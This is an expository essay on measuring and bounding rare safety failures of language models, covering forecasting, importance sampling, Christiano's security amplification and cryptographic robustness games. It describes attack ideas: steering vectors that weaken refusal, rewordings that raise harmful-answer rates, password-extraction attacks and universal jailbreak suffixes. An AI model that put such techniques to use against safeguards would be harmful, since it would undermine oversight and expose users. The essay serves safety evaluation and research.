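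The tests must also be independent draws from the distribution of later use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures failure rates from 9,000 answers per model and multiplies them by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. But the 9,000 answers come from only 90 prompts. If all the answers were harmless, the bound of 3 in 9,000 would apply only to further answers to the same prompts. For new prompts the sample size is 90, so the model could still fail every time on about 3% of them.

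### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Some researchers use a model's internals to estimate failure rates too low to observe, while others extrapolate from its sampled behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Suppose this probability is one in a million for one query and one in ten thousand for another. A single run of each would almost certainly look safe, even though the second query is a hundred times more likely to produce the behaviour.

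To forecast the highest elicitation probability among *n* future queries, they proceed as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a smaller test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in *n*.

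Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the line is nearly straight. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies ln *p* by the same factor. For instance, if one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third at each step gives forecasts of 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for one in 100,000.

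Jones and colleagues tested this with automatically generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so this one leans towards overestimates, which are safer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and waste auditing effort.

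Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, and test and deployment queries always came from the same distribution.

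On real prompts, the bias was in the opposite direction. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and in one example it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

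They traced the error to three sources. Sampling noise tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. And if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set missed, the forecast will be too low. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can correct this last error.

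Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that the forecast is accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In their main language-model experiment, the model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against it. At that frequency, a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model only to lower its risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

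A model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard and kept the split fixed, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method blocks training signals that would raise a risk score. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on the kinds of input included in training, so they have not yet shown that the method can make unforeseen kinds of failure predictable.

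### Importance sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model answers the same query harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, without trying to bypass the training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

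Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. *Importance sampling* instead draws answers from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary samples would contain one harmful answer on average. In their tests, importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

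The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can. But if the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of harmful answer that the original gives, a small sample will usually miss that kind and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and mistakes by the language model that judges which answers are harmful affect the estimate. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with counts from 10,000 samples but excluded queries whose count was zero, so their smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, were not checked directly.

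They also used these estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, and the forecasts were reliable. The queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, with a random 30% of the queries held out for testing. Nearly every request therefore had rewordings in both the test set and the remaining data, so the result is better evidence that the forecasts work for new wordings than for new requests.

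In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how probable rare failures are across prompts, using only the model's replies. They measure how severe each reply is, keep the prompts with the most severe replies, generate variations on these and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, five rounds reach events with a probability of about 10⁻⁵. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. Ordinary red teaming, in which testers search for prompts that cause failures, also finds severe cases, but it does not show how probable they are under any stated distribution.

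### Forecasts from real traffic

A developer with an earlier model in use can also test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take past conversations with identifying details removed, keep the beginning of each, and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI uses the method in its safety reviews before release. In their study of GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of unwanted behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release.

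This greatly reduces the mismatch between tests and use, though the 3/*n* bound still limits what the simulation can show about rare failures. Outsiders can seldom repeat the simulation because, as OpenAI notes, user conversations are private and developers usually cannot share them with independent researchers.

### When an attacker chooses the distribution

An attacker who knows one failing input can send it every time. If the system always responds to that input the same way, the failure probability under the attacker's distribution is 1, regardless of the failure probability on ordinary traffic.

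A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic bounds an attacker's success only if there is a limit on how much the attacker can favour particular inputs. If no input is more than *M* times as likely to come from the attacker as from ordinary traffic, the attacker's failure probability is at most *M* times the ordinary one. With an ordinary rate of 10⁻⁹ and *M* = 1,000, the attacker's probability is at most one in a million. But for someone who types the password into the password model, *M* is 2¹²⁸, which raises the bound to 1 and makes it uninformative.

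A guided search can quickly find failures that random testing almost never finds. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling. The median robot fell in about one of 110,000 episodes from random starting positions. They then trained a predictor on data from earlier, clumsier stages of the robot's training and used it to choose starting positions that looked dangerous. With this method, they needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall.

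Even users who don't intend an attack can shift the distribution enough to make failures far more likely. The Phi-4 request with an estimated rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. One of Angell and colleagues' rewordings, which used the word "belittle", had an estimated rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is 300 million times as high. Anyone who kept repeating the reworded question could expect a harmful answer within about 700 tries.

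A test distribution very close to the real one is not enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be arbitrarily close on two standard distance measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. For example, replacing one prompt in a million with a password hardly changes the distribution, but a billion uses would then include about a thousand passwords.

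### Requiring a low rate on many distributions

A defender can reply that a system should have a low failure rate on every distribution in some family, not only on ordinary traffic. Eshra and colleagues suggest such a standard. They generate random prompts using the token embeddings of a second language model (the vectors that represent its vocabulary), so each choice of second model gives a different distribution. They write that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under all of them. The measured probabilities varied substantially between distributions. Eshra and colleagues use these distributions to compare models under fixed conditions, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

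Checking a finite list of distributions is feasible. If a system passes a million tests on each of 1,000 distributions, we can be 95% confident that all 1,000 failure rates are at most about 10 in a million. Deciding which distributions belong on the list is much harder. If the set includes every distribution over the permitted inputs, it includes those that always produce the same input, so for a deterministic system the requirement becomes worst-case robustness again.

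To support a claim about attackers, the family would have to include at least:

- the prompts produced by every attack method within the attacker's budget, including methods that use the model's weights if the attacker has them;
- sequences of prompts that depend on the model's earlier replies, which Jones and colleagues left out by assuming attackers who do not adapt;
- prompts from people who know something the tester does not, such as a planted trigger;
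- prompts from attack methods that nobody has invented yet.

Testers cannot sample from an attack method that does not exist yet, so sampling cannot cover the whole family of methods. A claim about the whole family needs an argument that applies to every attacker within a stated limit. For example, the claim could require a low failure rate on every distribution that is easy to sample from.

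## Security as the difficulty of finding a bad input

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed almost exactly this requirement. He wanted an AI system to behave acceptably, with high probability, on any input distribution that is easy enough to sample from. In October of that year he restated the idea by defining the security of a policy (a system that turns inputs into actions) as the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly. He considered measuring the share of inputs that are bad, but thought difficulty was more meaningful, because if finding a bad input is exponentially hard, nobody will run into one in practice.

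The two versions are nearly equivalent. An attack program that outputs a failing input 10% of the time defines a distribution, and anyone with the resources to run the program can sample from it. If the system fails at most 1% of the time on every distribution an attacker has the resources to sample from, then no program the attacker can run will output a failing input 10% of the time. But "easy to sample from" has to account for the work of finding the sampler. Otherwise, the password would count as easy to sample, because a one-line program can print it.

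The attacker Christiano had in mind could be a search process as well as a person. He was looking for ways to train AI systems on human judgment, but people judge some inputs badly because of trickery, threats or bugs in the interface. A process that searches hard for whatever a human will approve of tends to find those inputs, and a model trained to imitate the human inherits the same weaknesses. Since a powerful enough attacker could always break a system's physical security, he would have been content with resisting attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce.

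Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, didn't see how this limit helps. He knew two ways to secure a system: prove it secure, or find the flaws before the attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which seemed very hard to write. The second approach fails if the attacker is even slightly smarter than the defender. Christiano responded by looking for a procedure that makes bad inputs harder to find, though he conceded that it doesn't use the limit on the attacker's power.

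### Bits of selection

To put a number on difficulty, Christiano imagined that somebody asks him to pick a query at random. He would choose among strategies that are not actively malicious. For example, he might type a uniformly random string with 5% probability, or ask about an event in his life with 2% probability. Often he would make up a random query and then pick one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. Write μ(*Q*) for the probability that this process produces the query *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is then

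*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, and a query of complexity *k* comes up about once in 2ᵏ draws. If the random strings are 128 bits long, the password in the password model has a complexity of at most about 132 bits. The string accounts for 128 of these, and the 5% chance of typing a random string accounts for about 4.

An attacker's strategy also has a complexity. If the attacker sends query *Q* with probability η(*Q*), the complexity is the largest value of log(η(*Q*)/μ(*Q*)) over all queries. This is the logarithm of *M*, the factor by which an attacker can favour particular inputs, but measured against μ instead of ordinary traffic. An attacker with *k* bits can therefore raise the failure probability to at most 2ᵏ times its value under μ. Christiano calls the *k* bits selection pressure, because someone can produce one sample from η by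 drawing about 2ᵏ queries from μ and selecting among them.

A single rare query can inflate the maximum. Suppose an attacker sends ordinary queries except for one in a million, which is a particular string with μ = 2⁻¹²⁸. That strategy has a complexity of 108 bits. Christiano suggested a smoothed version, which takes the lowest complexity of any distribution within a small distance ε of η and so ignores the rare string.

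He also estimated how many bits it takes to attack an unaided human, such as a thoughtful AI researcher who knows about all the issues anyone has thought of. Ten people who each write a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produce about 2 million a year, so they would need 50 years to write 100 million. But he suspected that even a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries, so he thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack.

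Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries (27 bits) would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (100 bits). He did not know where in between attacks would appear. These figures are his intuitions about a careful person, and the gap between them is far too wide to close by testing. If 10⁸ draws from μ contained no attack, we could be 95% confident that attacks have a total probability of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the simplest one would be at least 25 bits. Ten people would need 5 × 10²³ years to write 10³⁰ queries.

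Bits of selection also measure only how long blind sampling takes. If the password model scores partial guesses, an attacker finds the password quickly, even though its complexity is unchanged. A bad input can therefore have high complexity and still be easy to find. Christiano said of his formula, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use", and expected that somebody could do better.

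### Security amplification

Christiano distinguishes two ways a system can fail. Suppose an agent misbehaves at random on one day in a million. If three such agents vote, the majority misbehaves on only about three days in a trillion. He calls reducing random failures in this way *reliability amplification*. It doesn't help against an input that makes the agent misbehave every time, because copies that read the same persuasive argument will all be persuaded. *Security amplification* means combining copies of an agent into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

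Each round of security amplification has to multiply the effort an attack requires. If every round doubles that effort, 20 rounds raise it a millionfold, compared with 21-fold if every round only adds the original amount. The group is much slower than a single agent, so after each round the developer trains a fast model to imitate the group, a step called *distillation*, and builds the next group from copies of that model.

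His proposal for building the group is *meta-execution*, in which no agent looks at the whole input. The input is split into a tree of messages, each with a little text and some pointers to other messages or to agents. The first agent might see only "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where the colours stand for pointers. It can follow a pointer, create another agent, ask an agent a question, or reply. Following a pointer or asking a question uses one unit of a fixed budget, and an agent that asks a question must also give part of its budget to the agent it asks. The final output is also read in pieces, through questions such as what its first character is.

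The argument that this improves security goes as follows:

1. Let *a* be the complexity of the simplest attack on one agent.
2. Suppose the group can split every query above some basic level *b* into simpler queries, and that *b* is below *a*, so the basic queries are all safe.
3. A query slightly more complex than *a* then reaches the agents only in pieces simpler than *a*, and none of these can be an attack.
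4. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than *a*. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack, and so on.

Because complexity is a logarithm, adding a fixed number of bits each round multiplies the number of random draws an attacker needs, which is the kind of growth Christiano wants.

The second step needs a reason why a subquery should be simpler than the query it came from. "When did [a] happen?" could arise from asking whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, or a consequence of the Spanish flu, or from many other questions. The random process μ can reach the subquery through any of them. If μ generates subqueries half of the time and each query has *N* of them, then

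μ(*Q*′) ≥ Σ μ(*Qᵢ*) / 2*N*,

where the sum runs over all the queries *Qᵢ* that lead to the subquery *Q*′. For *N* = 16, the subquery is simpler than its parents if more than 32 equally likely parents lead to it. In other words, it must leave out more than 5 bits of information about where it came from. With 1,024 equally likely parents it leaves out 10 bits and is 5 bits simpler. If every split did this well, fifteen rounds would raise the simplest attack from 27 bits to 102.

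But an attacker will look for questions that split badly. A question built around one bizarre name may produce a subquestion that contains the name and could hardly have come from any other question. Christiano thought a sound definition would need the links between questions and subquestions to form a *small-set expander*, a network in which every small set of points has many links leading out of it. He did not show that any way of splitting questions has this property.

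The agents also influence which questions they see, since they write the messages they send one another. Christiano hoped they would steer away from anything likely to exploit them, so that an attacker who controls the input would also have to overcome their efforts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) looks at helper systems that train or monitor a more capable AI, and treats this kind of steering as the best case. Attacks on a helper are more likely when training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper's mistakes.

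A group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question looks harmless, but together they start a search that may not leave the user in control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and argued that if many good people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness has no effect on what it computes. Christiano agreed that alignment does not carry over automatically from the agents to the group. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation and combine them without introducing any. He considered it an experimental question whether hard tasks can be split in this way.

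### A magic phrase

Christiano tested the idea on imagined weaknesses, looking for one that amplification would not make much harder to exploit. In his first case, an agent fails badly whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". A group of these agents cannot simply find the phrase and block it. The attacker may be smarter than the group, so the group has to fix weaknesses without knowing what they are.

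In meta-execution, no agent receives the sentence as a string. One agent sees one word and answers questions about it, another sees the next word, and others work with descriptions such as "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". A sentence containing the phrase can go through the system without any agent putting the words together. The agents can also vary their own wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force a particular unusual phrase into a message. Instead of typing the phrase, the attacker has to create a situation in which the agents are likely to produce it themselves.

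The phrase may still turn up by chance in a long computation, but reliability amplification can correct for this. If the phrase ruins one run in a thousand, a majority vote of three independent runs fails about three times in a million. Handling a long message word by word would be very slow, but the work can be spread over several rounds, with the first splitting messages into sentences and a later one splitting sentences into words. An agent that fails on a common phrase such as "one more" is too insecure for any of this to help, just as reliability amplification cannot help an agent that is usually wrong.

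### An argument that convinces at every level

Splitting up sentences does not protect against an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because somebody still has to evaluate the argument. Christiano suggests having one agent judge abstractly whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], without opening the pointers, while other agents examine the individual steps.

This can go wrong because a single step is misleading, in which case a further round can break that step down, or because the sequence of steps looks sound as a whole when it is not. In the second case, an attacker might construct an argument that convinces the agent, and the agent might also be convinced by the abstract evaluation of that argument, by the evaluation of that evaluation, and so on. Such an argument is a fixed point that further rounds don't remove, so however many rounds the developer runs, an attack would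 never be harder than finding that one argument.

Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example. He also doubted that such an argument would count as a vulnerability, since it would convince the agent for reasons the agent endorses on reflection. That reply depends on what counts as failure. An argument that leads the system to cause a disaster is still a failing input, no matter how often the system has checked its reasoning.

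When an intuition cannot be broken down, he proposes that the group randomly vary the details of the question, compare the answers to similar questions, and treat the intuition as one piece of evidence among others.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people can evaluate arguments in pieces. It wrote short structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Evaluation through one or two levels of supporting steps did better than chance, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible by itself. This supports the idea that split evaluation can catch some bad arguments, but the experiment did not measure how much more work an attacker would need to get one accepted.

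### Hardness amplification in cryptography

Cryptographers have proved that a similar kind of amplification works for some problems. *Counterexamples to Hardness Amplification Beyond Negligible* (Dodis, Jain and colleagues, 2012) traces the first such result to Andrew Yao. His construction starts from a weak one-way function, which attackers can invert on, say, half of its inputs. The strengthened function applies the weak one to many independent inputs, and an attacker has to invert all of the outputs. Yao's theorem implies that efficient attackers then succeed with only negligible probability.

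*Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles* (Canetti, Halevi and Steiner) extends this to any puzzle whose maker can check the answers, even if the solver cannot. If no efficient algorithm solves one puzzle with probability noticeably above ε, then none solves all *n* independent puzzles with probability noticeably above εⁿ. For ε = ½ and *n* = 40, εⁿ is about one in a trillion.

The proof turns an algorithm that is too good at many puzzles into one that is too good at a single puzzle. Take two puzzles, and suppose an algorithm solves both with probability δ², where δ is above ε. There are two possibilities:

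- For some choice of the first puzzle, the algorithm solves the second with probability at least δ. Keep that first puzzle fixed, put any new puzzle second, and the algorithm solves it with probability δ.
- No first puzzle has this property, so the algorithm solves the second puzzle less than a fraction δ of the time. Since it solves both with probability δ², it must get the first right in more than a fraction δ of the runs in which it gets the second right. Put the new puzzle first, generate second puzzles together with their answers, and rerun the algorithm until it gets a second puzzle right. Its answer to the new puzzle is then correct with probability of at least about δ.

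Either way, someone can solve a single puzzle with probability above ε, which contradicts the assumption. The second case works only because whoever generates the extra puzzles can check the answers. Canetti and colleagues also describe puzzles that nobody can check efficiently, and solving many of these is no harder than solving one.

The method makes inputs longer. According to *Input Locality and Hardness Amplification*, the number of copies grows like (1/ε) log(1/δ), where ε is now the attacker's failure rate on one copy and δ is the attacker's final success rate. If attackers can invert a function 90% of the time, reducing their success rate to one in a billion takes about 200 copies.

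Security amplification has no such theorem and lacks the conditions that make the cryptographic proofs work. The puzzles are drawn independently at random, whereas the agents are copies with identical weaknesses, and the pieces they receive all come from one input that an attacker designed. An attacker has to solve every puzzle, but corrupting a single agent in an important position might be enough to corrupt the group, so adding agents can create more ways to attack it. Whoever makes a puzzle can also check the answer, while there is no general way to check whether a plan or an argument is bad, and Christiano relies on a stronger, already amplified overseer to recognise it.

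Even in cryptography, repetition does not always help. Dodis and colleagues note that it may not increase hardness at all for general interactive protocols, in which attacker and defender exchange several messages. Under additional assumptions, they also constructed one-way functions and signature schemes for which the attacker's success probability stops falling at some negligible level, however many copies are used. In the one-way function, the attacker combines all the challenges into a single tree of hashes, and one lucky collision at the top solves every challenge. The fixed-point argument would defeat security amplification in much the same way, because the attacker could do the hard work once and use the result in every round.

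Better results are possible for specially chosen functions. Ilango and Lombardi's *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* constructs families of one-way functions for which an attacker with *T* steps can invert all *k* instances with probability only about (*T*/2ⁿ)ᵏ, the same as brute force. For *n* = 128, *k* = 2 and 2⁶⁰ steps, this is 2⁻¹³⁶. The proof assumes that a strong form of program obfuscation exists and that certain logic problems have no real shortcut.

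### Objections and Christiano's replies

Difficulty depends on which resource is measured. An attack may need few queries but a lot of computation, or almost nothing except inside knowledge. Christiano accepts that this makes "more secure" ambiguous, but replies that amplification only has to raise some notion of difficulty substantially. That is a reasonable first goal for research, but a guarantee needs more, because an attacker can choose the easiest route available. For example, making random search a million times longer does not help against someone who can read the weights.

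Amplification can at best remove the weaknesses that came from the human. Each distillation step trains a new model, which may fail on inputs of its own, and some models may be unable to represent a secure policy at all. Christiano treats these as separate problems to address with adversarial training, formal verification and tools for looking inside models. He points out that testing alone may fall short. If the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, the 25th takes about a year and the 45th about a million years. A system in wide use could encounter those later failures even if its developer had fixed every failure that a year of searching could find.

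In a note he later added to the proposal, Christiano wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution alone clearly cannot work. He had already warned that even if meta-execution could carry out useful tasks, it would be hard to tell whether it made a system more secure.

Wei Dai gives translation as an example of a skill that cannot be broken into parts. A bilingual person has learned from thousands of sentences and can use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence, so a group whose members each see one word loses most of it. Christiano proposed breaking tasks down anyway and accepting the loss. After enough rounds, the human overseer could answer only the billion most common queries, about 30 bits' worth, which is close to the 27 bits Christiano was willing to trust. To translate French, for example, the group would have to recover its knowledge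 of the language from dictionaries and other outside sources. This works only if enough copies of such a limited overseer can still reason their way to anything, a question Christiano left open.

Dai argued that the same loss would affect the group's ability to be helpful. People rely on knowledge they cannot put into words to work out what somebody means, notice that a request is ambiguous and judge what the person would object to. A group that works in small pieces would therefore take requests too literally. It could try to learn these skills from people outside the group, but showing them large pieces of input could expose them to attacks, and small pieces would lose the information again.

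Christiano called this objection reasonable but not decisive. In his view, an AI that hacks a bank because its user asked it to make money has made a mistake of competence, and a fairly capable system should be able to avoid it. He wants amplification to preserve a narrower property, that the system does not deceive its users or work to stop them from correcting it. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that has this property from the start and becomes more competent with each round of amplification. Dai doubted that such a core could both fit into small, safe questions and contain enough understanding of people to be useful.

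## A formal game against an attacker with limited computing power

Christiano wanted to measure how hard a bad input is to find, but he did not believe in the formula he had written. Cryptographers usually express this kind of difficulty through a game in which a *challenger* sets a random task and an attacker tries to complete it. A scheme counts as secure if no attacker within a stated limit wins too often. Garg and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning.

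### The moves of the game

Their game needs a distribution *D* of labelled examples, a training algorithm *L* and a perturbation budget *b*.

1. The challenger draws *m* independent examples from *D* and uses *L* to train a classifier *h* on them.
2. The challenger draws a new input *x* with label *y* from *D* and sends both to the attacker.
3. The attacker can run *h* on chosen inputs and draw more examples from *D*, and then outputs an input *x*′.

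The classifier *h* outputs either a label or ⋆, an alarm that signals tampering. An attacker who leaves *x* unchanged wins if *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*. An attacker who changes *x* to *x*′ wins if *x*′ is within distance *b* of *x* and *h*(*x*′) is neither the correct label *y* nor ⋆.

The attacker loses if the classifier raises an alarm on a changed input, but an alarm on an unchanged input counts as an error. If false alarms did not count, a useless classifier that answered ⋆ to everything would have zero risk under attack. Some systems cannot use the alarm. For example, a car that reads a traffic sign has to act on some label, however suspicious the image looks.

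The attacker has black-box access to *h* by default, and in a stronger version also gets its code. For a chatbot, *x* might be a forbidden request and *x*′ the same request with some text added. The attacker would win if the chatbot gave a harmful answer to *x*′.

### One formula for three kinds of risk

For a class 𝒜 of attackers, Garg and colleagues define the risk as

AdvRisk(*L*, 𝒜) = sup Pr[*A* wins],

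where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all attackers *A* in 𝒜. The probability covers the training data, the test example and any random choices that *L* or *A* makes. To get the risk of one finished classifier, we let *L* be an algorithm that always outputs that classifier.

The choice of 𝒜 determines which kind of robustness the formula measures:

- If 𝒜 contains only the attacker who always returns *x* unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary error rate on *D*, which is what distributional robustness limits.
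- If 𝒜 contains every attacker who respects the budget *b*, with no limit on computation, it gives the worst-case adversarial risk.
- If 𝒜 contains only those attackers who respect *b* and are circuits of at most *s* gates, it gives the *computational risk*. A circuit is a network of elementary operations, or gates. Each query to *h* also takes a gate, so *s* limits the number of queries too.

Suppose a classifier gets 3% of natural images wrong (its ordinary risk), a failing input lies within the budget for 60% of images (its worst-case risk), and the best attacker with *s* gates finds one for 8% (its computational risk). Computational risk always lies between the other two, because the attacker can return *x* unchanged and can't do better than one with unlimited computing power.

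### Asymptotic and concrete security

Garg and colleagues state their main definition asymptotically. For a family of tasks, one for each input length *n*, they call a learner computationally robust with risk *R*(*n*) if, for every polynomial *s*(*n*), attackers with *s*(*n*) gates win with probability at most *R*(*n*) plus a negligible amount. The concrete version uses fixed numbers and requires that attackers with at most *s* gates win with probability at most *R*. Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, writes hardness assumptions in a similar form, as claims that no algorithm running for time *t* succeeds on instances of size *n* with probability better than ε.

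Garg and colleagues, like Naor, regard the choice between the two versions as a matter of style. That is reasonable for proofs, but an asymptotic statement by itself implies nothing about any single model. It would still be true if the first million models in the family failed on everything.

The asymptotic terms can also mislead at realistic sizes. The function 2^(−*n*/1000) is negligible, but at *n* = 128 it equals 0.92. An attack that takes 2^(*n*/10) steps does not run in polynomial time, but at *n* = 128 it needs only about 7,000 steps. Conversely, Chan, Freitag and Pass note in *Universal Reductions* that a computation of *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but not feasible. A deployed chatbot also has no obvious *n*. Its developer can train a larger model, but that is a different system with its own failures.

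Exact sizes matter in theory as well. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study a game in which the attacker can send any inputs at all and the defender can flag suspicious ones. To win, the attacker's inputs must get mostly wrong answers while drawing flags about as often as natural inputs do. They proved that every classification task that a small enough circuit can learn has at least one of two things:

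- an attack of size about *S* that defeats every defender much smaller than √*S*, or
- a defence of size about *S* that resists every attacker much smaller than √*S*.

If *S* is 10¹² gates, the weaker side has well under a million. A definition stated only in terms of polynomial time cannot express this result, because √*S* is polynomial exactly when *S* is.

The proof assumes that each question has one right answer, so if two models disagree, at least one is wrong. This reasoning fails for text generators, because a question can have many right answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task that has neither such an attack nor such a defence when the gap is somewhat less than quadratic. A defender can still resist attacks on that task by doing extra computation after the attacker's input arrives.

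### The attacker who prints the answer

If the model is already fixed and fails on *x*\*, and the attacker may submit any input, then a small circuit that only outputs *x*\* always wins. The supremum in the concrete definition includes this circuit even if nobody knows how to write it. So once *s* is large enough to write down one failing input, the computational risk equals the worst-case risk. The claim that no efficient program finds hash collisions has the same problem, because a short program can print a collision that is written into it.

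Similarly, a circuit somewhat larger than the model can have all the weights built in, so the black-box and white-box games give the same risk against a fixed model when *s* is large enough.

In the asymptotic setting, we can rule out stored answers by requiring the attacker to be one program that works for every size *n*, as Rogaway describes for hash functions. A finite program cannot store a separate answer for each of infinitely many sizes. But this does not help with a single deployed model, where one stored answer is enough.

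A perturbation budget gives partial protection against stored answers, because the attacker's output must lie close to an *x* that the challenger draws later. A stored answer therefore wins only on the test examples near it. If every request needs its own failing input, no circuit of feasible size can store enough of them to win often. The definition fails when one short answer works for most requests.

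Suppose there is a text *u* that makes a chatbot comply with any forbidden request that comes before it. If *u* is 200 characters long, it takes 1,600 bits at one byte per character, and a program that appends it to *x* is only slightly longer. As long as the budget allows 200 extra characters, the computational risk is close to 1, even if finding *u* would take every computer on Earth a century.

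### Drawing something at random after the attacker is fixed

Drawing the password at random solved this problem for the password model. The game of Garg and colleagues already draws the test example after fixing the attacker, but this does not help against *u*, which works on every request.

When the game measures a training algorithm, the challenger also draws new training data for each game. If each training run produces a model with a different universal prompt, a stored *u* will usually fail, and the computational risk can be low. But that result describes the training algorithm, while users talk to one model that has already been trained.

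A developer could instead add randomness while the model is in use, for example by giving each conversation a secret string that changes how the model processes its input. This string can then be drawn at random in the game, and *u* has to work for most strings. The definition makes sense again, but whether the risk is low depends on how much the string changes the model's weaknesses.

### Treating the model as one member of a family

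Cryptographic theory usually treats a hash function as one member of a large family, in which an index *K* identifies each member. The challenger draws *K* at random and gives it to the attacker, who must find a collision for that member. *K* is public, and drawing it at random only ensures that nobody could have written the collision into the attacker's program beforehand.

Rogaway objected that SHA-1's designers never claimed to have drawn it at random. Even if one treats its 160-bit starting value as the key, a method that finds collisions for the value SHA-1 uses would probably work for other values too.

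The same objection applies to a language model if we take the random seed of the training run as *K* and give the attacker the finished weights. Developers do not release a randomly chosen run, and a universal prompt for one run may work on many others. Gluch and colleagues distinguish a universal perturbation, which fools one model on most inputs, from a transferable attack, which fools every model in a class. If *u* is both universal and transferable, a program with *u* written into it wins whether the challenger draws a new request, a new model or both.

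Some difficulty remains even with a truly random key. Under the usual concrete definition, a cipher has 128-bit security if no attack program that takes time up to 2¹²⁸ has a high probability of success. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, gave strong evidence that considerably faster programs exist for the cipher AES-128 and three other widely used cryptographic standards. These programs rely on precomputation, and the definition does not count the time spent on it. Bernstein and Lange see this as a flaw in the definitions and compare several ways of fixing it. A universal prompt is similar to precomputed data because somebody has to search for it once, and everyone can then reuse it.

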